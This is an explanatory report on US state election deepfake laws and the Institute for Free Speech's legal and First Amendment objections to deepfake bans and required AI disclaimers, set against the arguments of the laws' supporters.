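# The Institute for Free Speech on State Election Deepfake Bills

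## What do state election deepfake laws do, and how has the Institute for Free Speech responded to them?

The Institute for Free Speech is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C. that challenges limits on political speech in court and argues against them before lawmakers and regulators. It opposes laws on election deepfakes. An election deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI or other digital tools, that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. Texas and California passed the first state laws on election deepfakes in 2019. By June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) had counted 31 states with such laws.

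### Bans and disclaimer laws

Of those 31 states, 28 have disclaimer laws, which allow the fabricated media if they carry a notice that they were manipulated or made with AI. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain election deepfakes even when the sponsor labels them.

Under a law Louisiana enacted in June 2026, a sponsor can keep running an ad with a fabricated video of a candidate confessing to taking a bribe if the ad carries a clear warning about AI. Viewers would know how the video was made but would have to judge the accusation themselves. In Maryland, the video would be unlawful even with that label. This comparison and the NCSL figures come from the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), which also describes a real labeled ad, the Republican National Committee's 2023 video of an imagined America after Joe Biden's reelection, marked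 "Built entirely with AI imagery."

In *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein adds a category that overlaps with both, made up of laws that give people a kind of property right in their face and voice. The firm reads the laws in Montana and Virginia as letting a candidate sue over an AI imitation much as a company sues over a stolen trademark. Most of these laws protect everyone, not just candidates, and some exempt political campaigns.

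### Texas, California and Minnesota

Texas Senate Bill 751 amended section 255.004 of the state's Election Code to make it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The offense covers only video, so it does not apply to a cloned voice on a phone call. It also does not apply to federal races, a gap that Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* describes in its coverage of a US Senate race that featured several AI-generated ads.

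Texas legislators tried to widen the law with House Bill 556, which failed in June 2025. The bill would have covered pictures, audio and text, according to the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a separate free-speech group that criticized it. TribTalk's *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* (2019) predicted that judges would strike down the original statute, but Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* still listed the Texas ban among the laws in effect in August 2026.

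California's milder law, Assembly Bill 730, requires a disclaimer. For 60 days before an election, section 20010 of the state's Elections Code forbids distributing materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate without a notice that it "has been manipulated." The law applies only to people who act with "actual malice," meaning that they know the material is false or recklessly ignore the possibility, and who intend to hurt the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. Satire and parody are exempt. The law was originally set to expire in 2023, but in 2022 the legislature passed Assembly Bill 972, which extended it until 2027.

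The California News Publishers Association raised the free-speech objection as early as 2019, when it opposed the bill. Its representative told legislators that they already had a remedy for disinformation: "We have more speech." The association cited a manipulated video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seem drunk. *The Washington Post* and others had debunked it, as the law review note *Election Integrity and the First Amendment* recounts.

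Minnesota's 2023 ban covers deepfakes spread without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. It applies "with or without disclosure," according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The ban originally covered the 90 days before an election. In 2024 the legislature tied one part of that window to party nominating conventions and the other to the start of absentee voting. The penalties are among the heaviest in the country, with up to five years in prison for repeat offenders and removal from office for a candidate who breaks the law, according to Reason's *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech*.

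The table sets the three states' provisions beside Maryland's ban of 2026.

| Law | Kind | When it applies | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 751 (2019) | Ban, video only | 30 days before an election | Misdemeanor: up to one year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| California AB 730 (2019) | Disclaimer law | 60 days before an election | Civil suit by the candidate for an injunction or damages |
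| Minnesota HF 1370 (2023), amended by HF 4772 (2024) | Ban | 90 days before a party nominating convention, and from the start of absentee voting before a primary or general election | Up to five years in prison for repeat offenders; loss of office |
| Maryland SB 141 (2026) | Ban | All year | Up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine |

### What else varies

The definitions vary widely. Maryland's law covers images, audio and video that falsely depict a person in a way that looks or sounds genuine. Indiana's depends on whether a reasonable person would be unable to recognize the media as altered, and Oregon's applies to campaign ads that use synthetic media, according to 2024 summaries by Montana Legislature staff. Louisiana's disclaimer law covers only messages that urge a vote for or against a candidate. Like the Texas ban, it excludes federal candidates, so it doesn't require a label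 on a deepfake of a congressional candidate.

According to WashU Law, most pre-election windows last between 60 and 120 days. Texas's window is unusually short, while Maryland's law has no window and applies however far away the election is.

Intent requirements narrow these laws considerably. Under Maryland's year-round ban, prosecutors must show that a person knowingly or recklessly made, used or spread the deepfake to produce materially false information, and that the person had an aim such as influencing how someone votes. They must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law does not define that harm, so speakers have to guess what counts. According to the Kansas Press Association article, misleading voters about a candidate is not automatically enough.

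State laws generally exempt satire and parody, and most also let broadcasters show a deepfake in genuine news reporting, often on the condition that they tell viewers when they doubt its authenticity. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* finds that states differ more on who may enforce the laws. In most states, the depicted candidate can sue the ad's sponsor to have it taken down. California has let anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can enforce the law.

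Disclaimer laws can carry heavy penalties. In Montana, a candidate can ask a court to stop an unlabeled deepfake. The state's commissioner of political practices can also investigate a complaint and fine a first offender up to $500, and must refer repeat offenders for criminal prosecution. *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank separate from the Institute for Free Speech, explains that a third violation can bring two years in state prison. Colorado bases its fine on the amount the sponsor spent promoting the deepfake, according to an NCSL presentation to Utah lawmakers. In Louisiana, a missing label is punishable by up to a $2,000 fine, two years in prison or both if the ad damaged a candidate's reputation or deceived voters.

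Label requirements also differ. Some states, including Colorado and Utah, require the notice to include details such as who created the deepfake, when, and how they edited it, according to Axios. Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata, the hidden data stored with it.

### From two states to 31

Few states passed election deepfake laws in the four years after 2019, but the number then rose quickly. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that supports these laws, lists them in its *Tracker* of state bills, which runs to June 15, 2026. Counted by each state's first enacted bill, the list includes two states in 2019, three in 2023 (Minnesota, Washington and Michigan), 16 in 2024, seven in 2025 and five in the first half of 2026. The total of 33 is two more than NCSL's figure. One of the two is Massachusetts, whose law lapsed in February 2025. The other is presumably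 due to a disagreement about which statutes belong on the list.

Public Citizen reports that election deepfake bills had bipartisan support in every state where one has passed. Littau (2026), who surveyed the provisions of 20 states' laws, describes a bill that the Georgia House approved by a wide margin. House members wrote that advancing AI posed "a unique danger" to the state's elections and that they wanted to protect both free elections and free speech. Georgia still has no such law. Its Senate tabled a House bill in 2024, and a later bill passed both chambers in 2025 but failed in January 2026.

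Governors have also vetoed election deepfake bills. Louisiana's governor rejected two in June 2024, two years before the state enacted its disclaimer law, and Virginia's governor rejected two more in March 2025. In Alaska, a bill passed both chambers in 2026 only after legislators removed the part about election deepfakes.

Not every enacted law is in force. By August 2026 courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's, on NCSL's count, which left 29 states with laws in effect. (California's entry covers more than one statute, because the state added three in 2024.)

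By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads in the 2026 election cycle that were created or enhanced with AI. Nearly $80 million had been spent on them, and about seven in ten carried no AI disclosure. The count includes harmless uses of AI, so it is a poor measure of how many ads broke a law.

### The constitutional test

The dispute over these laws is largely about whether they pass a test called strict scrutiny. The First Amendment allows some laws about speech, but judges are most suspicious of those that single out speech by its subject. To survive, such a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Coleman (2025), testifying for FIRE on a Vermont bill, S. 23, explained that if a less restrictive measure would serve the government's purpose, the legislature must use it instead.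 Coleman added that the government must prove with concrete evidence that the problem exists and that its regulation is necessary to solve it.

Almost nobody denies that honest elections are a compelling interest, so the second half of the test usually matters more. Opponents can argue that a label would have been enough instead of a ban, or that existing defamation law or a public rebuttal by the candidate would have been enough instead of a required disclaimer. Coleman applied the test to Vermont's disclaimer bill, S. 23, which the state enacted anyway in March 2026.

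### The Institute for Free Speech

Bradley A. Smith founded the Institute for Free Speech in 2005 as the Center for Competitive Politics, and it took its present name in October 2017. Smith had been chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. According to the Institute, he kept a file there of letters from ordinary citizens who had run into trouble with campaign finance rules, including one who vowed never to take part in a campaign again.

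The Institute's best-known case is *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. It became co-counsel after David Keating, who ran a small group called SpeechNow.org, asked for legal help in 2007. The group's victory in the federal appeals court in Washington created super PACs, committees that may raise unlimited sums for election spending if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Keating became the Institute's president in 2012 and built a staff of litigators. The Institute also organized supporting briefs in *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend on elections. It says it has won four major victories since 2015 against laws that require groups to disclose their donors.

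The Institute for Free Speech is small for a national advocacy group. Its revenue grew from about $374,000 in 2006 to $3.7 million in 2023, and it spent $3.1 million in 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Institute for Free Speech*. It takes no government money and gets about 5 percent of its funding from for-profit corporations.

The Institute for Free Speech was critical of campaign regulation before it took up AI. It describes the rules as a "complex maze" that makes it wise to hire a lawyer before criticizing a candidate, and it attributes much of the pressure for new ones to politicians who want to silence critics and get reelected. On this view, an AI label is one more compliance duty on top of many, whereas supporters of the deepfake laws are concerned first with voters being deceived.

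### What the Institute has published and filed on AI in campaigns

The Institute published Alex Baiocco's analysis of state deepfake laws, "Political 'Deepfake' Laws Threaten Freedom of Expression," on its website on January 5, 2022. Only Texas and California had such laws then, and ChatGPT would not be released for almost another year. *Destined to Deceive*, a later article in the *Michigan Law Review*, cites Baiocco to support the point that the statutes may be overbroad, meaning that they reach so much protected speech that they would discourage lawful expression. No one had challenged any of the statutes in court when that article went to press.

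Its next two documents went to federal agencies. In July 2023, Public Citizen had petitioned the FEC to apply an old federal ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deepfakes of opposing candidates. Smith and Eric Wang, a senior fellow, asked the commission to deny the petition in Institute for Free Speech's *REG 2023-02* (2024), dated January 31. They asked the agency to accept their comments after the deadline because that month a super PAC had released a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, and New Hampshire voters had received robocalls in a fake Biden voice urging them not to vote in the primary.

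Smith and Wang argued that the commission had no power over a matter that belongs to defamation law, and that a rule against "damaging" deepfakes would be too vague. But they wrote that the Institute "does not contend that defamation is protected speech."

Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy, two nonpartisan advocacy groups, took the opposite view. They told the commission that a rule against fraudulent election messages would strengthen First Amendment values, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). Later in 2024, the commission declined to make the rule, and its chairman explained his vote with the majority in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*. The Institute had asked for this result, but so had several other commenters, who made the argument about the commission's authority before the Institute did.

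The second federal filing opposed a disclaimer rule. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had proposed that political ads on the air carry the statement "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." On September 19, 2024, Smith and Gary Lawkowski, another senior fellow, urged the agency to drop the plan. *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking* (Smith, 2024) argues mainly that Congress never gave the FCC this power, that the key definitions are vague and overbroad, and that the disclaimer would take up time in a short radio ad. Smith and Lawkowski allowed that reasonable people may disagree about what, if anything, to do about AI in political ads, and said the decision belonged to Congress.

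The Institute for Free Speech also emails subscribers a digest of news about political speech. One issue included a congressman's call for guardrails on AI in political ads and an opinion piece titled "Artificial intelligence is free speech, let's treat it that way." The digest relays other people's views, so it is poor evidence of the Institute's own position.

In neither federal filing does the Institute take a position on a state bill or ask a legislature for amendments, and the filings don't show whether it has also written to state lawmakers. Some of their reasoning is still relevant to the state laws. Public Citizen's petition would have exempted parody and any deepfake with a prominent enough disclosure, roughly as a state disclaimer law does. The FCC's proposal was broader than most state statutes because it covered content "generated using computational technology" whether or not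 it misled anyone.

The complaints about vague standards and the burden of a label still apply when a legislature writes the rule, but the argument about agency power, which takes up much of both letters, does not.

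## Why does the Institute object to bans on election deepfakes?

The Institute mainly objects that a ban makes officials decide what a piece of political speech means and whether it is a joke. It also argues that defamation law already deals with the worst cases. Alex Baiocco called such laws a threat to freedom of expression in the title of a 2022 analysis, but Smith and Wang gave the detailed reasoning in comments they filed for the Institute with the FEC in January 2024.

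The Institute's comments opposed Public Citizen's petition, which was milder than a state ban because it covered only federal candidates and their agents and exempted clearly labeled deepfakes. Applying the Institute's reasoning to the bans in Texas, Minnesota and Maryland therefore requires some inference, though those bans raise many of the same questions about intent and satire.

### The test of damage

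Federal law forbids candidates from falsely claiming to act for an opponent "on a matter which is damaging" to that opponent. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to apply this rule to deepfakes made to damage a rival. The Institute for Free Speech answered that nobody could apply a test of damage consistently, because the damage depends on how each viewer understands the picture.

Smith and Wang compared the "damaging" test with a standard the commission had already had trouble with, which covers ads that promote, support, attack or oppose a candidate. Officials applying that standard can at least look for explicit language, but a fabricated image may contain no words. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 campaign finance case, the Supreme Court rejected rules that depend on how different listeners understand a speaker's meaning. Smith and Wang argued that a "damaging" test would fail for the same reason.

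The Institute gave two examples from that month, the Dean Phillips chatbot and the fake Biden robocall. It asked whether the chatbot would be damaging if it misstated Phillips's positions, or if his campaign simply found it unhelpful. It also asked how the commission could know whether the robocall had hurt Biden, since he was not on the New Hampshire ballot and his party had not sanctioned the primary.

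The robocall is the weaker example. As Cooksey noted in a footnote, the commission explained in 2002 that "damaging" refers to communications intended to suppress votes for the candidate they misrepresent. Biden's supporters were running a write-in campaign for him in New Hampshire, so a call telling voters to stay home fits that definition fairly well. The chatbot is harder to classify because its makers wanted Phillips to win.

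In its own comments three months earlier, Public Citizen (2023) argued that officials can normally presume an intent to deceive, because deceiving voters is the whole point of fabricating convincing footage of an opponent. A person who forwarded a deepfake in good faith, after taking reasonable care, could rebut the presumption. This is a sensible answer about deception, but it doesn't resolve the Institute's question about damage, because a video can fool people without making them think less of the candidate.

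The Texas and Minnesota bans partly avoid the problem of proving that a speaker intended to injure a candidate, because they also apply if the speaker intended to influence the election result. That makes the test easier to apply but much broader, since almost everyone who makes a campaign ad wants to influence the result. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* criticizes both "injure" and "influence" in the Minnesota law as subjective and central to protected political speech. Texas used the same wording before deepfakes existed, in a law against campaign messages that disguise their true source. The state's highest criminal court struck down that law, according to FIRE.

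### The pictures of Trump and Fauci

In June 2023 Ron DeSantis' presidential campaign released a video with AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination, hugging Anthony Fauci. Fauci had led the federal infectious disease institute during the COVID-19 pandemic and was unpopular with many Republicans. One picture showed Trump kissing Fauci's nose, according to UVA Today's *Is That Real?*. The video mixed the fakes with real photographs and audio of the two men, which Loewenstein (2024) says made it even harder to tell what was real. The campaign later admitted that the pictures were fake, and pointed out that Trump's campaign had posted an AI image of DeSantis riding a rhinoceros.

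Public Citizen cited the pictures as an example of the deception it wanted the FEC to stop, since the hug never happened. The Institute for Free Speech used them to show that the proposed test would not work. The pictures contain no language that attacks Trump, so an official could find them damaging only by relying on context. On that reasoning, a voter who admired Fauci might have liked Trump better for the hug. According to The Regulatory Review, the Republican National Committee argued more narrowly that the DeSantis campaign had not broken the federal law because it had not impersonated Trump or claimed to act for his campaign.

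The Texas ban excludes federal races, so it would not have applied to the real video. The ban's other elements are easier to see in a hypothetical race for governor where one candidate uses the same video against another.

Timing and consent are easy to determine. DeSantis' video came out about nine months before Texas and Minnesota held their presidential primaries on March 5, 2024, far outside the 30-day window in Texas's ban and the original 90-day window in Minnesota's. The same video released two weeks before a primary would fall inside both windows. Minnesota's ban applies only if the depicted person did not agree to the deepfake, and a candidate is very unlikely to have agreed to a rival's attack. The Texas offense does not depend on consent.

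A rival campaign that sponsors the video fairly clearly intends to influence the election result. Proving an intent to injure would require the reasoning from context that the Institute distrusts, but neither state requires that proof if an intent to influence the result is shown. Intent is less clear when a voter reposts the video because it is funny.

Realism is the element that takes the most judgment. UVA Today describes the pictures as realistic, and the genuine photographs around them would help them pass as real. But some viewers might find the kiss on the nose too absurd to believe. Texas bans only deepfake videos, and these fakes were still pictures shown within a video, so a court there would also have to decide whether the whole video counted as a deepfake.

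The imaginary sponsor's video would still have been illegal in both states if it had carried an on-screen notice that the pictures were fake. Public Citizen's proposal would have allowed the video if the notice was prominent enough.

### Parody

Public Citizen proposed exempting parody whose "purpose and effect" is not to deceive voters. The Institute for Free Speech replied that the commission had a poor record of recognizing parody. The musician Kid Rock had distributed materials for a supposed US Senate campaign, then said they were a parody to promote concerts. Three commissioners voted to dismiss the complaint against him, but the commission's lawyers and another commissioner treated the materials as serious.

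The second case involved two political committees whose names spelled "ASS PAC" and "TROLL." Two commissioners accepted that they were satire. The commission split 3–3 on whether to pursue the case and eventually voted 4–2 to drop it as a matter of discretion.

These cases support the claim that officials disagree about satire, but neither involved fabricated footage of anyone. The commissioners had to decide whether a candidacy or a committee was real. A deepfake law can use a narrower test based on whether a reasonable person would take the footage as genuine. Public Citizen relied on a similar test from a federal court, based on whether a misrepresentation would deceive people "of ordinary prudence and comprehension." The picture of DeSantis on a rhinoceros would plainly be allowed under that test, but a deadpan imitation that fools some viewers and amuses others would still be a hard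 case.

Smith and Wang did not argue that officials would enforce a ban selectively against their political opponents. They came closest when they said that campaign operatives routinely file frivolous and politically motivated complaints. Such complaints would be a reason to worry about any law that lets rivals start a case, but the Institute mentioned them only to show that campaigns know defamation belongs in court.

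### Defamation and fraud law

The Institute wanted courts to handle harmful deepfakes under defamation law, which covers false statements that injure a person's reputation. Its comments cited a 2014 federal case in Virginia in which the defendant had altered images of the plaintiff in Photoshop. Smith and Wang saw no important difference between altering images by hand and using an AI image generator. They acknowledged that defamation is hard for public figures to prove because they must show actual malice, which California's 2019 law also requires. Deliberately fabricating a scene could still meet that standard.

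The Institute also said that when a false ad runs, the candidate's lawyers usually send a letter demanding that the sponsor and the stations stop running it, and more determined candidates sue. One such suit, in Nevada, settled for $150,000 in 2009. The Institute admitted that courts had decided few defamation cases about AI-generated content, but thought judges rather than the FEC should develop that law.

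Defamation suits usually end long after the election, so even a candidate who wins damages cannot recover lost votes. They also don't address deepfakes that do harm without hurting anyone's reputation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties research group, gives the example of a fake video in which an election official tells people the wrong time to vote. The example appears in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, which defended AB 2839, a 2024 California law against deceptive election media.

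The two sides disagreed more sharply about fraud. The Institute read the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation as covering an ad that pretends to come from an opponent's campaign. Public Citizen argued that a deepfake does much the same thing, because its maker puts words in the opponent's mouth. If Jones publishes a leaflet saying that Smith believes the sun goes around the earth, voters know the claim comes from Jones, and Smith can correct it. If Jones posts a convincing video of Smith saying so, voters think they have heard it from Smith, even with Jones's name on the post.

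This is Public Citizen's best argument, because it allows officials to ask who was really speaking without judging whether a political claim is true. It applies better to invented speech than to the Trump and Fauci pictures, in which nobody says anything.

### How the petition ended

The FEC rejected the petition on September 19, 2024, in a bipartisan vote, after receiving more than 2,000 comments. It issued an interpretive rule, which is guidance that does not bind campaigns, instead of a new regulation. The commission confirmed that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies "irrespective of the technology used." It did not say whether a deepfake of an opponent breaks that ban, so it will decide case by case, as The Regulatory Review explains.

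Cooksey, the chairman, quoted the Institute's statement that the commission has no authority over defamation. He also wrote that a court would probably strike down a ban on deceptive AI ads because less restrictive measures were available, and doubted that the agency was ready to tell unlawful deepfakes from parody. These First Amendment views were his own, not a ruling by the commission, and he considered the lack of legal authority reason enough to refuse. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, accepted that the agency's powers were limited but thought it could have clarified several points before the November election if it had moved faster.

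### *Alvarez* and the remedy of more speech

Many critics of deepfake bans argue that false political messages should be answered with counterspeech, meaning public rebuttal, an argument the Institute left out of its FEC comments. These critics rely on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act, a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honors. TribTalk applied the decision to the Texas ban in 2019, reasoning that a political deepfake is essentially a lie told for political benefit. Stewart and Littau (2026), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, also conclude that *Alvarez* gives false political speech strong protection.

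No opinion in the case won a majority. The leading one held that the government cannot punish a statement simply because it is false, but it left room for laws against defamation, fraud, perjury, impersonating government officers, and lies told to obtain money or some other valuable benefit. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, noted that valid laws against false speech usually apply only where specific harm is likely. The question for a deepfake ban is therefore whether it targets such a harm or falsehood in general.

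EPIC argues that many election deepfakes resemble lies that the law already punishes. One of its comparisons is to misappropriation, the use of another person's name or likeness for one's own advantage. In 1924 Washington's highest court stopped a political party from falsely implying that a candidate endorsed it, and in 1941 Oregon's highest court held a business liable for signing a man's name to a letter that urged a veto. The DeSantis video fits the comparison reasonably well, since his campaign used Trump's face to compete with him for the same office.

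California's AB 2839 also required that the deepfake be reasonably likely to cause a particular harm, so it fits Breyer's description more closely. The Texas and Minnesota bans depend on the speaker's intent and have no such requirement, so EPIC's defense of the California law supports them less well.

The Court in *Alvarez* also thought that true information could expose the lie. The government could publish a list of medal recipients, and anyone could check a claim against it. EPIC points out that no comparable record exists of everything a candidate has said or done. It cites research in which people failed to spot deepfake videos while overestimating their ability to do so. It also argues that false stories spread so quickly online that a correction may arrive only after the harm is done, and that recommendation algorithms may keep the correction from the people who saw the original.

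Public Citizen adds that a candidate who denies a deepfake sounds self-interested, and that voters must weigh the denial against what they think they saw. It also warns of a "liar's dividend," in which a candidate caught doing something wrong releases deepfakes to cover it up, and the conflicting footage makes the public doubt the genuine evidence.

Counterspeech sometimes works. Journalists debunked the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi in 2019, and *Election Integrity and the First Amendment* concludes that the first four states to regulate election deepfakes relied too little on rebuttal. Cooksey thought in 2024 that people could still recognize much AI-generated content, and noted that doctored pictures are nothing new. In 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph of Senator Millard Tydings with a former Communist Party leader. The press and public quickly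 recognized it as fake, but Tydings still lost his seat.

His point about detection is much weaker now than when he made it. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, oppose broad bans but still describe the generative AI available in the 2026 midterms as cheap and convincing. EPIC's argument about timing is strongest for a deepfake released in the last days of a campaign and much weaker as a justification for Maryland's year-round ban.

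### What better drafting could fix

A legislature can meet several of the Institute's objections by dropping the test of damage, asking whether a reasonable viewer would believe the footage, and requiring proof that the speaker knew it was false. It can also explicitly exempt satire, as most states do, although Tech Policy Press complains that laws like Minnesota's often lack this exemption.

Powers Gardner and Cleland warn that if a law defines AI narrowly, a dishonest campaign can produce the same lie with a different tool, while a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing. They want legislators to punish specific kinds of deception however people produce them. They also report that election officials now worry more about fabricated evidence of fraud than about fake candidate ads. In June 2026, someone used AI to alter footage of ballot counting in Los Angeles County, which a law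 covering only fake depictions of candidates would not address.

*Destined to Deceive* proposes a more flexible rule. Courts would consider all the circumstances and ask whether the person who made or shared a deepfake could have foreseen the harm. This would spare harmless deepfakes that a checklist might prohibit, and it would remove fixed windows before an election. But outcomes would depend heavily on context, which is what the Institute objects to.

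Even if legislators word an exemption for satire carefully, a prosecutor or judge still has to decide whether a particular video qualifies. A cautious speaker may stay silent rather than risk a decision that it doesn't.

The supporters' own reasoning also weakens the case for a ban that covers labeled media. Public Citizen told the FEC that a prominent disclosure would "eliminate the element of deception and fraud." If so, preventing fraud is a reason to require a label, but not to punish a sponsor who has used one. Defenders of the bans in Texas, Minnesota and Maryland need another reason, such as evidence that viewers ignore labels or that people remove them before sharing the video.

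## Why does it also object to required AI disclaimers?

The Institute objects to required AI disclaimers mainly because vague definitions leave speakers unsure which ads need a notice, and because the notice takes up time the speaker paid for. Smith and Lawkowski made both arguments in their September 2024 comments to the FCC, and the Institute had touched on labels eight months earlier in its comments to the FEC. Both filings concern federal proposals. The 26 states with disclaimer laws in effect in August 2026 wrote their own definitions and notices, so the objections fit some of those laws much better than others.

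### Arguments that apply only to the FCC

Much of the FCC filing is about whether the agency had the power to require AI disclaimers. Congress already requires many political ads to name who paid for them, and requires federal candidates to say on the air that they approve their ads. Smith and Lawkowski reasoned that because Congress wrote those rules but none for AI, the FCC could not add its own. The agency relied on a section of the Communications Act that lets it make rules "necessary to carry out" the rest of the Act. Smith and Lawkowski called this circular because no other part of the Act deals with AI-generated content.

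State legislatures don't face that objection, but federal law limits what they can ask of broadcasters because it bars stations from censoring candidates' ads. Public Citizen, which supported the FCC's plan, complained that current interpretations of federal communications law keep states from regulating deepfakes consistently across all platforms.

The Institute also faulted the FCC for estimating the rule's effect on small broadcasters and cable companies while ignoring campaigns and advocacy groups. The duty to estimate these effects comes from federal administrative law, but state disclaimer laws burden campaigns and advocacy groups too. Smith and Lawkowski noted that the country has nearly 520,000 elected officials and that volunteers run many campaigns. Someone in each campaign has to decide whether an ad needs a disclaimer, then deal with opponents who demand the ad's removal.

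This may be a bigger problem under state laws than under the FCC's plan. Many state laws cover images and online video, so they affect local candidates who could never afford television ads. Some also let a wide range of people go to court. In Michigan, the attorney general, the person depicted, an injured candidate or a group representing deceived voters can ask a judge to stop an unlabeled deepfake.

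### Which ads need a label?

The FCC's definition covered depictions of people or events "generated using computational technology." Campaigns make nearly all their ads on computers, so Smith and Lawkowski argued that a literal reading would require the notice on almost every ad, which would defeat its purpose. If the FCC meant something narrower, speakers couldn't tell whether they needed the notice for an obvious computer-made parody, a photograph of an opponent with a shadow added, or a portrait in which a filter had removed the candidate's own wrinkles.

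Indiana's disclaimer law handles most of these examples better. Campaign Legal Center (2025) describes it in a court brief defending California's AB 2839. Indiana requires a notice only if someone altered the media without the depicted person's consent, the result is a materially inaccurate picture of that person's speech, appearance or conduct, and a reasonable person could not recognize the change. Candidates consent to the removal of their own wrinkles, and viewers recognize an obvious parody, so neither would need a notice. The shadow example is harder because darkening an opponent's face changes their appearance without consent, and people will disagree about whether the change is material.

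North Dakota's 2025 law is closer to the FCC's proposal. It requires a disclaimer on political content that imitates a human by sight or sound and was made even partly with AI. As Campaign Legal Center describes the law, the content does not have to be misleading. An ad might therefore need the disclaimer if an AI narrator reads a true script or if an invented police officer calls a candidate soft on crime. *Deepfake 2024* (2024), a law article, excludes the ad with the invented officer from its discussion of deepfakes because the ad depicts no real person. It also excludes a real speech that a candidate's staff edited to remove blemishes and awkward pauses.

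Texas considered a similarly broad rule in 2025, when its House passed HB 366. FIRE objected that the bill would require a disclaimer on any political ad containing "altered media," even if nothing in the ad was misleading.

Supporters of labels have accepted part of this criticism. Public Citizen told the FCC that labels should not be required on "all or virtually all political advertisements." It proposed requiring them only for content completely or predominantly generated by AI, or significantly edited with AI tools. That would probably exempt the wrinkle filter. But the proposed test measures how much work the AI did, which is a poor guide to whether the ad is deceptive. A campaign could have to label a harmless AI landscape, yet could argue that it needed no label for a real speech in which AI had changed a single word. Indiana avoids this problem by basing its test on what a reasonable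 viewer would notice.

### Speakers who refuse the label

Some disclaimer laws are prohibitions with an exception for labeled media. Michigan forbids certain deceptive media in the 90 days before an election unless the media carry the required notice. Public Citizen's petition to the FEC had the same structure.

In its reply to the petition, the Institute for Free Speech said many speakers would feel a disclaimer "would detract from their message" and would leave it off. The commission would then still have to make the difficult judgments of whether the ad was damaging and whether it was a parody.

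That is true, but speakers who refuse to add a disclaimer have a choice that a ban would not give them. Michigan also narrows the remaining questions by prohibiting a depiction only if the speaker knows it is false, intends to change votes by making people believe it, and is reasonably likely to deceive them. A satirist who expects the audience to get the joke does not have that intent, though a judge may still have to decide whether to believe the satirist.

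### How much airtime a notice takes

Smith and Lawkowski acknowledged that each required statement may seem trivial by itself, but they objected that several quickly add up in a 30-second ad.

California's AB 2355, one of the state's three 2024 laws, requires an eight-word notice: "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Reading it aloud takes roughly three seconds at an ordinary pace of about 2.5 words a second, so it takes up about a tenth of a 30-second ad or a fifth of a 15-second one. The table gives the same calculation for three other notices. All of these figures are calculated from the notices' wording, not taken from the Institute.

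| Notice, if spoken | Words | Seconds | Share of a 30-second ad | Share of a 15-second ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2355 | 8 | 3.2 | 11% | 21% |
| Washington (five words, read at the start and the end) | 10 | 4.0 | 13% | 27% |
| FCC proposal | 13 | 5.2 | 17% | 35% |
| Michigan, read once | 17 | 6.8 | 23% | 45% |

How much of an ad's time the disclaimer uses depends on the medium. A radio ad has no picture, so the disclaimer must be spoken. If a law accepts written text on a television or online ad, the disclaimer takes up part of the screen but no airtime.

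The Institute's point that required statements add up is well supported for radio. A federal candidate's approval statement takes about 13 words. An outside group needs at least 24 to say who paid, give a web address, state that no candidate authorized the ad and accept responsibility for its content. With the FCC's notice added, required statements would take up about 15 seconds of a group's 30-second ad and about ten seconds of a candidate's.

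In *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld a San Francisco rule that would have filled 35 percent of one group's printed ad with the names of its sponsor and top donors. Campaign Legal Center relies on that decision and also cites a case in which a trial judge limited the city's donor notice to 40 percent of an ad. The Center suggests that a judge could likewise cap an oversized AI notice without striking down the whole law. A three-second AI notice is modest by that standard, although it comes on top of the sponsor's notice.

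Supporters also have a reason to resist smaller notices, since a label can only inform people who see or hear it. Beller (2025), in *In Support of S. 23*, told Vermont legislators that the disclosure must be "very clear and prominent." However, a more prominent notice takes up more of the ad.

### Compelled speech and *Citizens United*

A required notice also makes speakers say words they did not choose. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. The Institute does not make this argument by name in its FCC comments, but it comes closest when it says that the extra statement reduces speakers' "ability to convey their own message."

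The plaintiffs who challenged AB 2839 made the compelled-speech argument explicitly, and FIRE makes a version of it about AI labels in general. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* notes that people are free to disclose their use of AI, but objects to bills that would force them to, such as Washington's HB 1170. That bill is much broader than an election law because it would require a hidden digital marker in AI-generated images, video and audio of all kinds.

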